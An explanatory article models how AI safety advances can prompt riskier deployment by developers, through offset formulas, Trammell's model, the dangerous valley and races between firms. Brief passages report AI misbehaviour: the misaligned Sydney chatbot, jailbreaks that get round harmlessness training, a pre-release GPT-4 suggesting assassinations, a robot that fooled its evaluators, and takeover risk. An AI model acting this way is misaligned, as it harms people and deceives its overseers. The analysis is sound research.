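# Risk compensation and moral hazard from AI safety advances

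## How safety advances in AI could lead to greater risk-taking

A safety advance in artificial intelligence is any new safeguard, evaluation or alignment technique that would lower the risk from an AI system if nobody changed their behaviour. But people may well change their behaviour in response. A company that trusts its filters more might release a model sooner, and a government that trusts the company more might drop a planned rule. How much the advance lowers risk overall depends on the size of these reactions.

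Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, or seems to have. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an AI paper on the lessons of earlier technological disasters, uses seatbelts to illustrate how operators may respond to a safety feature with riskier behaviour.

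Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò et al., 2021) traces the term to nineteenth-century insurance, where some writers used it for owners who burned down their own property and others for mere carelessness. Economists later settled on the changes in behaviour that insurance causes. For example, an owner with no thought of arson might leave out an expensive fire protection system because the insurer will pay for a fire, though his building is no safer than before. Risk compensation is a response to increased safety, as when a climber buys a better rope and then tries a harder route. Her choice involves no moral hazard because she alone would bear the harm from a fall. An AI developer can easily be in both positions at once, with a safer model and a public that would bear most of the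 loss from a disaster.

Crowding out occurs when a developer does less safety work because others have done it. People often call this moral hazard too. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* corrects the same habit in climate policy, where many fear that schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight will weaken efforts to cut emissions. It points out that this is a case of one remedy displacing another, and that nobody has acquired insurance. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that publicly funded alignment research might replace work that AI companies would have paid for themselves.

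All of this depends on restraint, the gap between what a developer builds or releases and what it would if safety were no concern. A developer that already releases everything it can, as fast as it can, has no restraint to give up. In that case, a safety advance keeps its full benefit unless crowding out reduces it.

### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of a safety gain that changed behaviour removes:

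offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected with behaviour unchanged)

Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident each time someone uses it. If people use it 100 times a year, they should expect 2 accidents a year. A new safeguard cuts the chance to 1 percent, which would mean 1 accident a year at the same level of use. But people trust the system more and use it 150 times, so they should expect 1.5. Expected accidents fall by 0.5 instead of 1, so the extra use offsets 50 percent of the safeguard's benefit. The table gives the result for other responses to the same safeguard.

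| Uses after the safeguard | Expected accidents | Reduction from 2 | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −20% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 150% |

At 200 uses, the offset is full and the safeguard does not reduce accidents. Above 200, total harm is higher than before. The offset can also be negative, when a safety measure makes people more careful. Jebari and colleagues give the example of a sea wall, which might make people more relaxed about emissions but might also remind them daily that the sea is rising. In *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, Reynolds found that the general evidence was inconclusive and that the early evidence on climate engineering pointed towards the reverse effect.

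The baseline matters a good deal when applying the formula to AI. AI use has been growing quickly for reasons that have little to do with safety, and the offset should include only the growth that the safety advance itself causes. If use would have reached 140 anyway, the expected number of accidents was 2.8 without the safeguard and 1.4 with it. The actual 1.5 is close to 1.4, so the offset is about 7 percent, not 50.

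The other is severity, which a count of accidents can miss even though the formula concerns harm. If the increase from 100 to 150 uses takes the system into more sensitive work, where each accident does twice the damage, harm rises from 2 units to 3, and the offset is 200 percent rather than the 50 percent calculated from the number of accidents.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an extreme version of the argument about severity. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. A friend should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher and make the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail at some point, and more powerful systems fail more destructively, then a measure that delays the first failure makes it worse. They consider the reply that safety might improve faster than danger grows, but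 doubt it because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and because the last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest. They accept that measures to reduce the damage from a failure are a different case from measures to delay it, though they see difficulties there too. The argument rests on the strong assumption that failure is certain. If a measure has a fair chance of preventing failure altogether, whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the probability of failure and how much larger the loss would be.

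The size of the offset also depends on policy. Jebari and colleagues argue that talk of moral hazard makes substitution look inevitable, even though a government can pair one measure with another that limits the reaction. In the example, a rule that kept use at 100 would keep the offset at zero.

### How a safety advance could change a decision

A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help making a weapon, limits harm from a model already in use. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use it to decide whether and how to release the model. An alignment technique is a training method meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.

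Solving a safety problem could bring a model's release forward. Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand from those they can't. Dai argues that leaders will hold a model back while a visible problem remains open. Once researchers solve it, leaders will release the model with the hidden problems unsolved and less time left to work on them. Dai concludes that work on visible problems has low or negative expected value, at least where human survival is at stake.

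That conclusion holds only if leaders do hold back when they see safety problems. A commenter on the essay doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders usually treat visible problems this way, then the problems weren't delaying deployment, and solving them doesn't speed it up. Dai's argument and the objection can both be right, for different companies or at different times.

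A better safeguard could also lead a developer to release a more capable model than it otherwise would. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards. Determining whether this involved any risk compensation would require knowing what those companies would have released without the safeguards.

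Guest and colleagues also expect developers to feel comfortable deploying a system in more cases once its risks are lower. A reassuring evaluation could have the same effect without making the model any safer. For instance, a company that has tried a model with a few customers might open it to the public after such an evaluation. An alarming evaluation would instead encourage more restraint.

A company with a better-aligned model might also cut back on other precautions, such as human review of what the model does or monitoring for misuse. Reynolds argues from the economics of substitutes that when one protection improves, spending less on another can leave people better off overall. But cutting back can be a mistake if the two protections covered different dangers, or if the improved one works less well than the company thinks.

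Safety advances may also affect how governments respond to AI. *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay on the competition to build artificial general intelligence, predicts an intense public response that will obstruct deployment unless developers have a convincing solution to alignment. If so, a convincing solution would remove that obstacle. Guest and colleagues discuss the blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that Microsoft released in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky that it didn't, since the episode did little damage and alerted many people to a problem that RLHF might not solve in more capable systems. If Sydney had behaved well, governments might have been less inclined to prepare.

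### Effects that resemble risk compensation

Some safety research makes AI systems more capable, which can raise risk even if nobody feels any safer. Guest and colleagues note that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers would pay more for it and OpenAI had more money to train the next model. They also cite researchers who credited work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, with inspiring a method for handling longer inputs. Andrew Critch argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use their greater control over AI systems to ship products and build internal tools. Guest and colleagues are more doubtful about safety research raising capability by accident, given how many people are already trying to raise it on purpose.

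As a rough test, if a developer would have done the same thing even believing the new model was exactly as dangerous as the old one, the cause is capability rather than risk compensation. RLHF probably has both effects, since it makes a model more worth releasing and makes releasing it seem less dangerous. It is hard to say how much each matters.

Other techniques lower one risk while directly raising another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that this is true of aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Alignment makes such a system less likely to try to take power from humanity, but it also makes the system do what the people in control of it want, and some of those people may want to dominate everyone else.

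Their argument rests on how current techniques work, not on the meaning of "alignment". A system aligned with everyone's goals would leave no outsiders to be its victims, and partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system a dependable weapon. But training a model to be helpful and honest with current techniques makes it a better source of dangerous information. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but users keep finding prompts that get around that training, and a small amount of further training can overwrite it. Developers can also use the same techniques to give a model malicious goals. How far the danger spreads depends on access. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get dangerous information from it, while retraining it requires deeper access, which publishing its weights would give to everyone.

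GPT-4 is a small example. OpenAI first trained it to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used the intermediate version. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. This supports the claim that helpfulness training alone raises the risk of misuse. It also shows that the effect of alignment work depends heavily on the technique, because the later training was alignment work too and was meant to reduce that risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. They see less of a tradeoff in good governance and in research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs.

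They explicitly set aside the possibility that alignment work makes people careless by creating a false impression of safety, so their argument holds even if everyone's caution stays the same. The added misuse should therefore be subtracted from the expected reduction in harm before calculating any offset. If a technique prevents 10 units of accidental harm and adds 3 units of misuse, the expected reduction is 7. If changed behaviour lowers that to 3.5, the offset is 50 percent. Measuring against the original 10 would give 65 percent and wrongly attribute misuse caused directly by the technique to changes in people's behaviour.

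Finally, a safety claim may be false. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. They also describe "safety-washing", in which a company does work to look safe. Even tests done in good faith can mislead, because evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. When a claim is wholly false, no safety gain offsets the extra risk people take because of it.

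A safety gain can also be real but exaggerated. Suppose the safeguard from the table reduces the accident rate only from 2 percent to 1.8, but everyone believes the rate has fallen to 1 percent and raises use to 150. Expected accidents rise to 2.7, and the offset is 450 percent. People react no more strongly than before, but most of the gain they are reacting to doesn't exist.

### Why a full offset can be rational

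Formal models of a developer's choice can make the conditions exact, but the basic reason is visible in the 200-use row of the table, where people get twice the benefit for the same number of accidents. That is a sensible trade if the users bear the accidents themselves, but if the accidents happen to bystanders, the users have taken the whole safety gain as extra output and the bystanders are no safer than before.

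An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all of them among people who would get none of the money. Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which a badly aligned system isn't worth deploying but a somewhat better one is useful enough to deploy before anyone has reason to trust it.

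Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain 10 from releasing a model and lose 100 in a disaster, so it expects to profit from release if the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 20 and lose 1,000, so release is worthwhile for society only below 2 percent. The valley lies between 2 and 10 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the developer doesn't release the model. If an alignment technique then cuts the risk to 5 percent, the developer releases it for an expected profit of 5, while society gains 20 but takes on an expected loss of 50 from disaster.

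The offset formula does not apply here, because the unreleased model was causing no harm for the technique to reduce. The comparison must instead use total harm, which has risen from zero to 50. A further technique that cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would leave both sides better off, although it would remove far less risk than the earlier technique, which increased total harm.

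## How one developer responds when its systems become safer

The developer in the dangerous valley could only release its model or hold it back. Most companies can also decide how capable a system to build, how many people may use it and how much it may do without supervision, and they can increase each of these slightly when safety improves. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) works out how much a single rational developer would increase them. Competition tends to make the problem worse, but a safety improvement can raise overall risk even when there is only one company.

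### The model

In the model, a system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or proves safe for good. C stands for capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. S stands for safety work. People outside the company do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses C. Everyone survives with probability

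P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as C rises, though more slowly when S is large. At C = 1, for instance, the chance of survival is 37 percent with S = 1 and 61 percent with S = 2.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + k. C is the system's capability, measured by how much it adds to the developer's payoff, so technical improvements can differ in how much they raise C. k is the value the developer puts on life without the system, and it is above zero if the people in charge would rather live without AI than die from it. The developer picks the C that maximises its expected payoff, P(C + k), where P is the probability of survival.

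Raising C slightly has two effects. It increases C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and it reduces P at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer gains by going further as long as the first rate is higher, and should stop when the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. (Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives the same answer.) So

C = S − k and P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is smaller than k, the best C would be negative, so the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain.

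The effect of safety work depends on k. When k is zero, the exponent is −1 for any value of S. The developer doubles C each time S doubles, so survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, an offset of exactly 100 percent.

When k is above zero, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work backfires. With k = 1, the developer deploys nothing at S = 1, and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and survival falls to 61 percent. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and survival falls to 47 percent. If the developer had stayed at C = 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 39 to 22 percent. Instead it rises to 53 percent, an offset of 178 percent.

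Safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is below zero, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is worse than extinction. Such a developer takes a very large risk with an unsafe system and a somewhat smaller one with a safer system. At k = −1, the chance of survival is 14 percent when S = 1 and 29 percent when S = 4.

### A ceiling on capability

These results require that C can grow without limit, which Trammell calls unrealistic. At any given time, there is a level of capability and deployment beyond which a developer would gain nothing even if safety were no concern, because bigger systems also cost more. If that ceiling is C = 3 and k is still 1, the developer reaches it when S is 4, and any further safety work only raises the chance of survival.

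| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival (P) | Developer's expected payoff, P(C + k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 3.62 |

The chance of survival falls and then rises, but the developer's payoff rises at every step. The payoff must rise because a developer that left C unchanged would already gain from a safer system, and it changes C only to gain more. A company could therefore sincerely welcome each safety advance while the chance of catastrophe grew.

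The size of the advance also matters. Going from S = 2 to S = 4 takes the developer to the bottom of the dip. Going directly from 2 to 8 takes it past the dip and raises survival from 61 to 69 percent, with an offset of 71 percent.

Trammell thinks aviation followed roughly this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further work greatly lowered the chance of a crash on each flight, since flying recklessly would give passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. (The comparison is loose, because it counts total crashes at first and crashes per flight later.)

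His example of something far from its ceiling is heroin, which most people avoid because it is dangerous. He thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and end up killing more people. Similarly, he expects racing drivers to compensate more than ordinary drivers, because a little extra speed can win a race.

In the table, the developer responds one for one to added safety until S = 4, then stops responding. Trammell doubts that such an abrupt change is realistic. Close to the ceiling, extra capability adds almost nothing to the payoff, so a sensible developer stops a little short of it, and further safety work moves the developer slightly closer. The offset should therefore shrink towards zero without reaching it.

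### Safety work makes capability cheaper

Economics offers another way to understand the backfire. The developer wants two goods, capability and survival, and has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Doubling S lets it have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, and at that point each extra unit of capability lowers its chance of survival by half as much as before.

Trammell compares this to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes when carrots become cheaper. If she sees the two as near substitutes, she buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. If she wants them in a set ratio for a stew, she spends some of the savings on more potatoes. Between these cases is one where she buys exactly as many potatoes as before. A developer with k = 0 matches this middle case, since its payoff is PC and survival and capability are each worthless without the other. When k is positive,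 the payoff is PC + kP, so survival has some value even without capability. That makes the two closer substitutes, and the developer accepts a lower chance of survival when capability becomes easier to obtain.

Safety work tends to encourage a developer to build more capable systems. Survival is already certain at zero capability (C = 0), so safety work can't improve it there. Its benefit therefore has to grow from zero as capability rises, at least on average, and this rewards the developer for choosing more capability. An exception would be an advance that made modest systems much safer and powerful ones hardly any safer. Its benefit would shrink between those two levels of capability, which would reward the developer for keeping its systems modest.

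### From the dip to the dangerous valley

A fall in survival isn't necessarily a loss to anyone who shares the developer's values, so the dangerous valley also requires an externality. The simplest way to add one to the model is to give society a higher k. Suppose society values life without the system at 5, while the developer values it at 1, and both gain equally from each unit of capability. Society's payoff over the five rows of the table is then 5.0, 3.6, 3.8, 5.5 and 7.2. Society is worse off than with no system until S reaches about 6.4. If society's k were 100, society would be worse off until S reached about 101.

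This can happen even if the developer isn't mistaken about anything. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem, though they add that a developer that misjudges the risk can enter the valley without knowing it. They also say the valley exists for anyone who influences the decision, including regulators and the public. It can also occur before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that might be dangerous even inside the company.

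In Krueger's "ditch of danger", a badly aligned system stays off the market because it isn't very useful. The effect of a safety advance then depends largely on which failures it removes. A household robot that occasionally injures people won't sell, so its maker has to fix the problem before it can earn money from robots and build stronger ones. That is fine if the same fix keeps the stronger robots safe, but if they fail in ways the weak ones never did, the fix has mainly helped the maker build them. The outlook is worst if safety is all or nothing and very hard to achieve, because extra research then does little to make a powerful system safe but may still persuade a company to deploy it.

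*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found a similar valley in the timing of deployment. In the model, humanity faces a steady risk of extinction from other causes, and a working superintelligence would remove that risk. The risk of deploying one falls as safety improves. The best time to deploy is when waiting any longer would add more background risk than it would take away from deployment risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the deployment risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, the best time is when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

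Someone who cares mostly about their own survival, such as a government afraid of nuclear war, has a higher background risk to escape. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the same calculation leads the government to deploy once the risk from deployment falls to about 9 percent. If a newly published safety technique cut the deployment risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the government would deploy immediately, even though humanity would be better off if it waited.

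### Mistaken beliefs and slow reactions

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the true risk. A developer that underrates the risk will be more reckless at every level of S, but that alone doesn't determine whether safety work helps. Suppose the developer always believes S is twice its real value. With k = 1 and no ceiling, it chooses C = 2S − 1, and survival is 37 percent at S = 1, 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4. Survival is much lower than when the developer knows the true risk, but in that case too it fell as S rose.

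It matters more whether the developer overestimates or underestimates the latest improvement, because the same safety work can lower survival in the first case and raise it in the second. With k = 0, a developer that judged the improvement correctly would keep survival at 37 percent. If the developer mistakes a doubling of S for a quadrupling, it raises C from 1 to 4 when S goes from 1 to 2, and survival drops to 14 percent. If it mistakes a quadrupling for a doubling, it raises C only from 1 to 2 when S goes from 1 to 4, and survival rises to 61 percent.

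A commenter on Trammell's post thought the model's emphasis was wrong here, arguing that people who build AI and people who work on its safety want much the same things and mostly disagree about the facts. Trammell thought their values differed more than that, but accepted that disagreement about the facts could well be the bigger reason they value safety work differently.

Developers also take time to react. If a developer sets C before the safety work arrives, the safety work has its full benefit. The model assumes the developer sets C afterward, and reality lies somewhere between the two. In the k = 1 example, going from S = 2 to S = 4 raises survival from 61 to 78 percent while C stays at 1. Survival falls to 47 percent only when the developer moves to C = 3.

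The value of a delay is easier to calculate if the danger continues over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, treats loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that disaster happens given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a safety advance halves the hazard, and the developer eventually takes enough extra risk to return it to its original level.

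| Time before the developer reacts | Chance of catastrophe within the year | Offset over the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 11.3% | 100% |
| 3 months | 10.0% | 76% |
| 9 months | 7.2% | 25% |
| No reaction within the year | 5.8% | 0% |

The same delay makes risk compensation hard to observe. A researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a safety technique can't conclude that the plans won't change later.

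### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for survival, e^(−C/S), is used partly because it is easy to work with. One commenter objected that it makes even the smallest amount of capability dangerous, although some uses of AI clearly pose no existential threat. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. He also tried P = 1 − C²/S, under which small increases in capability beyond that point carry very little risk. With k = 0, survival is then 67 percent whatever S is, so the developer's added capability still cancels the entire safety gain. With k = 1, safety work still lowers survival, but by less than under the original formula. Survival falls from 80 percent at S = 5 to 75 percent at S = 16 and never goes below 67 percent.

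He suggests P = S/(C + S) as another alternative and says his results hold for it too. Safety work still reduces the risk that comes with capability, but the developer's response is far more abrupt. Under this formula, more capability always benefits the developer if S is above k and never does if S is below it, so the developer jumps from no capability to the ceiling as soon as S passes k. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, survival drops at that point from 100 to 25 percent, then rises with further safety work. All three formulas can produce a dip in survival when k is positive, but its depth varies widely among them.

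Every catastrophe in the model is equally bad. That makes sense for extinction, but less so for smaller disasters, because a more powerful system may do more damage when it fails, as Cappelen and colleagues stress. For smaller disasters, looking only at the chance of survival therefore understates the harm from a higher C. A developer that had to bear the extra damage itself would also raise C by less.

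Whether there is a ceiling depends partly on how much people value greater wealth, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without end. At 2, each doubling closes half the remaining distance to a maximum. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of what society should be willing to pay for AI safety, finds that most estimates for individuals are above 1, where wellbeing has a maximum. It also warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide on deployment. The version without a ceiling, in which safety work keeps backfiring, might describe them better than it describes the public.

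The size of k is also disputed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the 40 years an average person has left without superintelligence with the roughly 1,400 they might have if it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. With those numbers, launching it immediately increases the life expectancy of people alive today unless the risk of annihilation is above 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. A developer that accepted the first calculation would hold back from very little, because k would be tiny compared with what it hoped to gain. The paper counts only the interests of existing people, though, and extinction is a far greater loss for anyone who also counts future generations.

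Bostrom also considers how long a developer should wait for safer technology. The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little and it is better to launch early. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. Speeding up very slow safety research could therefore lead a developer to wait longer, which is the reverse of risk compensation.

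None of this gives a percentage offset for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so we cannot tell whether AI is now at the equivalent of S = 2 or S = 30. It may be easier to find out whether developers are holding anything back.

### Whether developers show restraint

In the model, restraint is the gap between the C that a developer chooses and its ceiling. Suppose two developers with k = 1 have both chosen C = 3 because S is 4, but the first has a ceiling of 3 and the second a ceiling of 20. When S rises to 30, the first developer cannot raise C, and survival rises from 47 to 90 percent. The second raises C to 20, which offsets about 90 percent of that gain, so survival reaches only 51 percent.

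A commenter on Trammell's post argued that safety concerns weren't holding AI developers back much, and perhaps never would, so developers had little restraint to give up if systems became safer. Trammell largely agreed about the present. The most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns did little to limit developers. But he thought this had a good chance of changing once someone could build a system that would bring utopia if it worked and disaster if it didn't. A cautious developer would then stop far short of the capabilities it could reach. He took no position on how large the effect of risk compensation would be for AI overall.

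The commenter also argued that safety research would help even if most developers did hold back. The main danger would then be a developer that underestimates the risk and presses ahead, and much technical safety research makes this less likely by helping people agree on how large the risks are. This is a good defence of evaluations and of research that reveals how systems fail, but a weaker one of a filter whose main effect is to make a release acceptable.

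Since then, at least one developer has shown restraint of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes the company as saying that it hoped to offer models of this class widely, but first needed better safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June, less than three months later according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards send queries on some topics to a less capable model.

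A developer with a positive k would act much as this one did, holding a model back until safeguards improved and then releasing it. The lag was also short, since the three months included at least some of the work on the safeguards. But the episode isn't evidence of a backfire. The safeguards may have removed most of the danger of a general release, and that danger was misuse in areas such as hacking and biology, which is very different from the all-or-nothing catastrophe in the theoretical model. The episode does make it harder to argue that developers have no restraint for better safeguards to weaken.

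### Trading safety against usefulness

The developer in Trammell's model reconsiders everything each time S changes, but real companies may follow simpler rules. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. It uses this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can try to enlarge the budget, or can improve the technology so that the same sacrifice reduces risk more.

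If the budget is fixed, the developer offsets none of the gain from better safety technology. A developer with a ceiling of 3 that always gives up 2 units of capability stays at C = 1, so going from S = 2 to S = 4 raises survival from 61 to 78 percent. A developer that aimed for a fixed level of risk would instead turn the whole gain into capability. An outsider could therefore learn more about the offset from knowing which rule a company follows than from any refinement of the survival formula.

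Redwood Research describes two situations in which the budget model works. In one, the developer shares the observer's values and beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because it thinks disaster would follow if a competitor a year behind caught up. It may well respond to a safety advance by deploying more, but the observer would have made the same choice. Better capabilities might even lead this developer to spend more on safety, because the faster it is already moving, the less it gains from further progress. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to other companies.

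In the other situation, the developer cares less about the risk than the observer does and makes concessions because influential people, such as valued employees who might resign, demand them. If those people are competent and can choose which concessions to ask for, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most for their cost, so the budget will still be well spent.

The model fails when the pressure comes from third parties whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the easiest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Outside assessors must focus on what they can justify to their own audience, and legislators must choose measures in advance and favour verifiable ones. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple ones.

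They also change what risk compensation would look like. If a developer is holding back to satisfy other people, its response to a safeguard depends on how much the safeguard reassures them, and may depend very little on S. A weak safeguard that looks impressive could let the company deploy far more, while a strong one that few outsiders understand could keep its full benefit, provided the company adopts it.

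A legal limit on total risk, such as a maximum chance of AI takeover per year, would give the developer a reason to choose the most effective measures again. But whenever the limit was binding, the developer would fully offset each safety advance by adding capability until risk returned to the limit. Redwood Research doubts that governments will adopt such a limit. It expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover a year, and thinks a government that believed those numbers would do something much more drastic than negotiate over the threshold. If a law does require companies to show that their risk is low, Redwood expects the assessments to be wrong.

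## How competition between developers changes the response

A developer without rivals gains only the revenue a more capable system brings in. With rivals, it can also take customers from them, and it loses customers if they release such a system first. A safety advance that every company can adopt therefore changes both what each company wants to do and what it expects the others to do.

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the value of finishing first leads developers to neglect safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) place it at the start of a growing literature on how technology races affect risk.

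### Spending a breakthrough on performance

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, describes a case where they don't. Researchers learn how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government how to do it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

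Developers trade safety against performance, much as investors trade risk against return. At any level of safety, there is a limit to how well a firm's system can perform. A firm that accepts more risk can build a system that performs better and will earn more if nothing goes wrong. A safety breakthrough lets firms make their systems safer without losing performance, or improve performance without adding risk. If one firm chooses safety and its rival chooses performance, the rival will probably win the market. Each firm therefore has a reason to use some of the gain for performance, but if they all do, none of them gets ahead.

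Jensen and colleagues use a related model in which this can be quantified. Each firm divides its computing power between safety and performance. Its chance of winning a prize equals its share of total performance, but if either firm causes a disaster, neither gets the prize. Suppose two firms are identical, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and safety gets harder to achieve in proportion to performance. If each firm finds it best to spend two thirds of its computing power on safety, the equations imply that each has a two-thirds chance of not causing a disaster. The chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is then 56 percent.

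Suppose a breakthrough doubles each firm's odds of avoiding a disaster at any given level of safety spending. If the firms changed nothing, those odds would be 4 to 1 and the overall chance of a disaster would be 36 percent. But each firm now has less to gain from further safety, so it moves computing power from safety to performance until each gets a roughly equal amount. The odds settle at 2.9 to 1 and the chance of a disaster at 45 percent, so the firms' response cancels about 44 percent of the reduction in risk. Both firms' systems perform about 35 percent better than before, and each firm still has an even chance of winning.

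Competition can erode the entire gain in the model of Trager and colleagues, but only if the firms have room to increase performance. The ceiling on capability in the single-developer model reappears here as what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where extra performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are probably at the boundary already. With companies that are somewhat careful, only the largest advances are sure to help. (The model leaves out the possibility that safety work helps researchers to push the boundary itself outwards. In that case some of the gain would go to performance after all, though probably less of it.)

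Total risk can also end up higher than if nobody had made the breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. The first condition, which also mattered in the single-developer model, seems hard to meet. The second is harder to judge, since nobody knows which formula describes the AI market. Other models of competition produce this increase in total risk more easily.

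### When lower risk makes it worth racing

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance at a steady speed until they decide to stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using the technology they already have is safe. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

When the hazard is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm does better to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the hazard is high, each firm wants to stop if the other stops and continue if the other continues. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Those are the preferences of firms that see a high hazard. If a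 safety advance lowered the hazard enough, the same firms would want to continue even if their rivals stopped.

One of the paper's examples, in which firms compete for market share, can be used to calculate the effect on total risk. Suppose a little more capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard is 0.2 at first and grows as the firms advance. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard reaches 0.8, and with these numbers they can be expected to stop there together. The chance of a disaster along the way is 78 percent.

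If the hazard were halved at every level of capability and the firms stopped where they did before, the chance of a disaster would fall to 53 percent. But the hazard now reaches 0.8 only at a higher capability. If the firms continue to that point, the chance of a disaster is 83 percent, an offset of 120 percent, because they stop at the same hazard as before but accumulate risk for longer on the way there.

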